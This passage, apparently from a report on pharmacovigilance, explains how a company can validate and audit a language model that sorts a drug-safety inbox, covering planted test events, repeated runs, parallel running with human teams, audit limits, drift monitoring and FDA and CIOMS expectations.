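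The team can test the whole path from inbox to database by planting reports of events in test messages. A report of a seizure could go in the last line of a long complaint about packaging, in an attachment, in a reply below an old email, or in a message that switches language halfway through. If the event disappears, the team can trace which step lost it. It is best to use a separate set for each situation, with at least 59 events in each, the minimum given earlier for a 5% limit. The results don't carry over to real messages, because staff who write test messages tend to write more clearly than worried relatives.

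Sets of nearly identical texts test whether the model responds to small words:

| Text | Assertion status |
|---|---|
| "She had a fit last week" | Present |
| "She may have had a fit last week" | Possible |
| "She didn't have a fit last week" | Absent |
| "The GP doubts that she had a fit last week" | Possible, with the GP's doubt |
| "We were afraid she'd have a fit last week" | Hypothetical |

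The record should contain a candidate seizure in all five cases, and only its status and the reasons for doubt should change. Scoring whole sets as well as single sentences is useful because a model that gets 95% of sentences right, with errors scattered at random, gets only 77% of these sets completely right.

Changing the name of the medicine should not affect the extracted event. If a model flags a possible seizure with a drug known to cause seizures but drops it with a new drug, it is judging whether the drug caused the event instead of extracting the event from the text. Shi and colleagues ran a related check on two models by replacing generic names with brand names or synonyms. The risk category changed in one pair out of eight, but the decision to abstain never changed.

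Repeated runs show how stable a model's output is. CIOMS treats this stability as a performance measure in its own right for systems that can give different answers to the same input. In the liver-injury audit, when the models had only the drug names, their three answers agreed for 89.5% to 94.7% of the 38 drugs. A team should report how many events the model catches on every run as well as its average recall. Suppose two models each catch 95% of 200 events. One misses the same 10 events every time, so repeating the run won't recover them. The other misses a random 5% each time, so only 77% of the events appear in all five runs, but keeping anything found in either of two runs cuts its miss rate to 0.25%.

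The team should also check whether the stated reasons match the passage. Software can confirm that a quotation appears in the message, but a person has to judge whether it supports the record. In the liver-injury audit, the models cited only papers from the packet, yet up to 8.8% of a model's cited answers misstated the strength of the evidence. Between 24.1% and 85.1% of each model's answers included a citation, so a perfect citation score could leave most of a model's output unchecked.

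### Running the model beside people

Having the model and the existing team work on the same material at the same time comes closest to a full rehearsal. *Validation of a Natural Language Machine Learning Model for Safety Literature Surveillance* (Park, Djelassi and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test at AstraZeneca, where safety teams sort thousands of articles by hand. The main measure was recall, because the biggest risk was missing a safety signal. The model's recall was comparable to the teams', and the company accepted the model only for the products where the researchers had rigorously shown that it was no worse than the manual process. All of the researchers worked for AstraZeneca.

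The product-by-product rule probably excludes products with little literature. Suppose a team and a model both truly find 95% of relevant articles. If their mistakes are independent, a company needs about 235 relevant articles to have an 80% chance of showing that the model is at most five percentage points worse. A product with 20 relevant articles a year would take more than a decade to reach that number. But pooling all products instead could hide a model's poor performance on one of them.

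Parallel running has a blind spot too, because nobody records an article that both the team and the model overlook. The overlap between them gives a rough estimate of how many there are. If the team finds 90 relevant articles, the model finds 90 and they have 81 in common, the estimated total is

90 × 90 / 81 = 100

Together they have found 99, which leaves one missing. The formula assumes that the two make mistakes independently. If there were also 15 vaguely worded articles that neither could recognise, the estimate would still be 100, so a parallel run still needs a random sample of the articles that both rejected.

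There is little published evidence on this kind of work. Kim and colleagues found only four core studies of language models for screening literature and retrieving safety documents.

### An audit plan

The company should write down what it will measure and when it will act before it sees any results. Here is a plan for the invented inbox, where the limits are also invented:

| Measure | Frequency | Expected result | Investigate if |
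|---|---|---|---|
| Events in 600 random discards | 30 messages each working day | 0 or 1 a month | 3 or more in a month |
| Events in 200 reviewers' rejections | Monthly | About 1 | 4 or more |
| Share of known real events that the model left to reviewers | Monthly | 42% | Above 50% |
| Share of all messages flagged | Daily, totalled monthly | 13.5% | Monthly figure below 12.5% or above 14.5% |
| Recall by sender, language, channel and length | Quarterly | Similar across groups | One group clearly lower |
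| Planted events, paired texts and repeated runs | After every change | No new misses | Any new miss of a serious event |

If the pile holds its usual 9 events, the limit of three finds triggers a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the model deteriorates and the pile holds 40, the limit has about a 54% chance of triggering an alarm in a given month and a 79% chance within two months. Detecting the problem sooner requires reading more of the pile.

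The third measure is the share of real events on which the model abstained. It should be reported separately because recall is often calculated only for the cases a model decides. In this inbox, that would be 110 out of 119, or 92%, which leaves out the 81 real events that went to reviewers. If more real events go to reviewers, the model's apparent recall may not change, but the result will depend more on tired people making the right decision.

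Dividing the data into subgroups soon leaves few events in each. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI (2025)* reports only 3 to 21 positive examinations for some rare findings and states that sampling noise dominates the resulting estimates. Even a model that catches all 21 events in a group could have a true recall as low as 87%. A team should report the number of events beside every percentage and combine several quarters of data before calling a small group safe.

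Drift is a gradual change in the messages or in how well the model handles them. The share of flagged messages is useful for detecting drift because it can be measured without labels. The team should be more suspicious of a fall than a rise, since fewer flags mean less work and people are unlikely to complain. The team should also watch for changes in medical terminology and in the mix of medicines, languages and message lengths.

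A new model, prompt or threshold changes which messages the system discards, so a sample of the old discards no longer represents them. The quickest check is to run both versions on the same month of messages and read everything that the old one kept and the new one discards. This fits CIOMS's advice to aim human checks at whatever has changed. CIOMS also suggests rechecking a fixed set of inputs with known outputs after each change. If the team uses those inputs to improve the prompt, they no longer provide an independent test, and the team needs new ones. Companies that rent a model should ask how they will learn of updates, because a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name.

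CIOMS also describes a change control plan that regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom developed for medical device software, and says its principles might suit drug safety. Under such a plan, a company describes the changes it plans to make, explains how it will test them and assesses their risks.

Stopping the system completely would leave the company with 833 hours of reading a month, so the plan needs smaller steps that staff can actually carry out:

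1. If the auditor finds a serious, unlisted event in the discards, the company reports it at once and searches the archive for similar messages.
2. If one channel, language or medicine does badly, people read every message of that kind.
3. If the monthly sample goes over its limit, the company lowers the discard threshold and rescores everything discarded since the last good audit.
4. If the cause is still unknown after a fixed time, the company returns to the last version that passed, or stops discarding messages.

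The plan should also state what the system must achieve before the company puts it back into use. Otherwise the company will probably base that decision on its growing backlog.

### What regulators expect

The FDA addressed validation in a January 2025 draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. Craven (2025) explains in *AI in drug development* that the draft applies when AI produces information that would lead to a regulatory decision about a product. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, describes a seven-step process for establishing whether a model's output is credible for a specific context of use, given the risk the model poses.

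The same model may be used to extract adverse events from the inbox for a person to check, or to discard messages that nobody will read. The second context of use is much riskier and needs stronger evidence. The ordinary reporting rules still cover an adverse event in a discarded message, so a company would gain little by arguing that the draft doesn't apply because the message never becomes information for a regulator.

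In June 2026, the January 2025 document was still the latest version on the FDA's list of publications, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. AI is one of 14 topics on the FDA drug centre's 2026 agenda of 85 planned guidance documents, according to RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*. The FDA's list also includes the guiding principles of good AI practice that the agency and the EMA issued in January 2026. These are general principles for developing medicines and set no maximum miss rate for a drug safety inbox.

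The company therefore has to choose its own limits and be ready to defend them. For each audit, it should keep the model version, the sampling method, the messages read, the share of planted events the readers caught, and the reason for each limit, so that an inspector can repeat the calculation.
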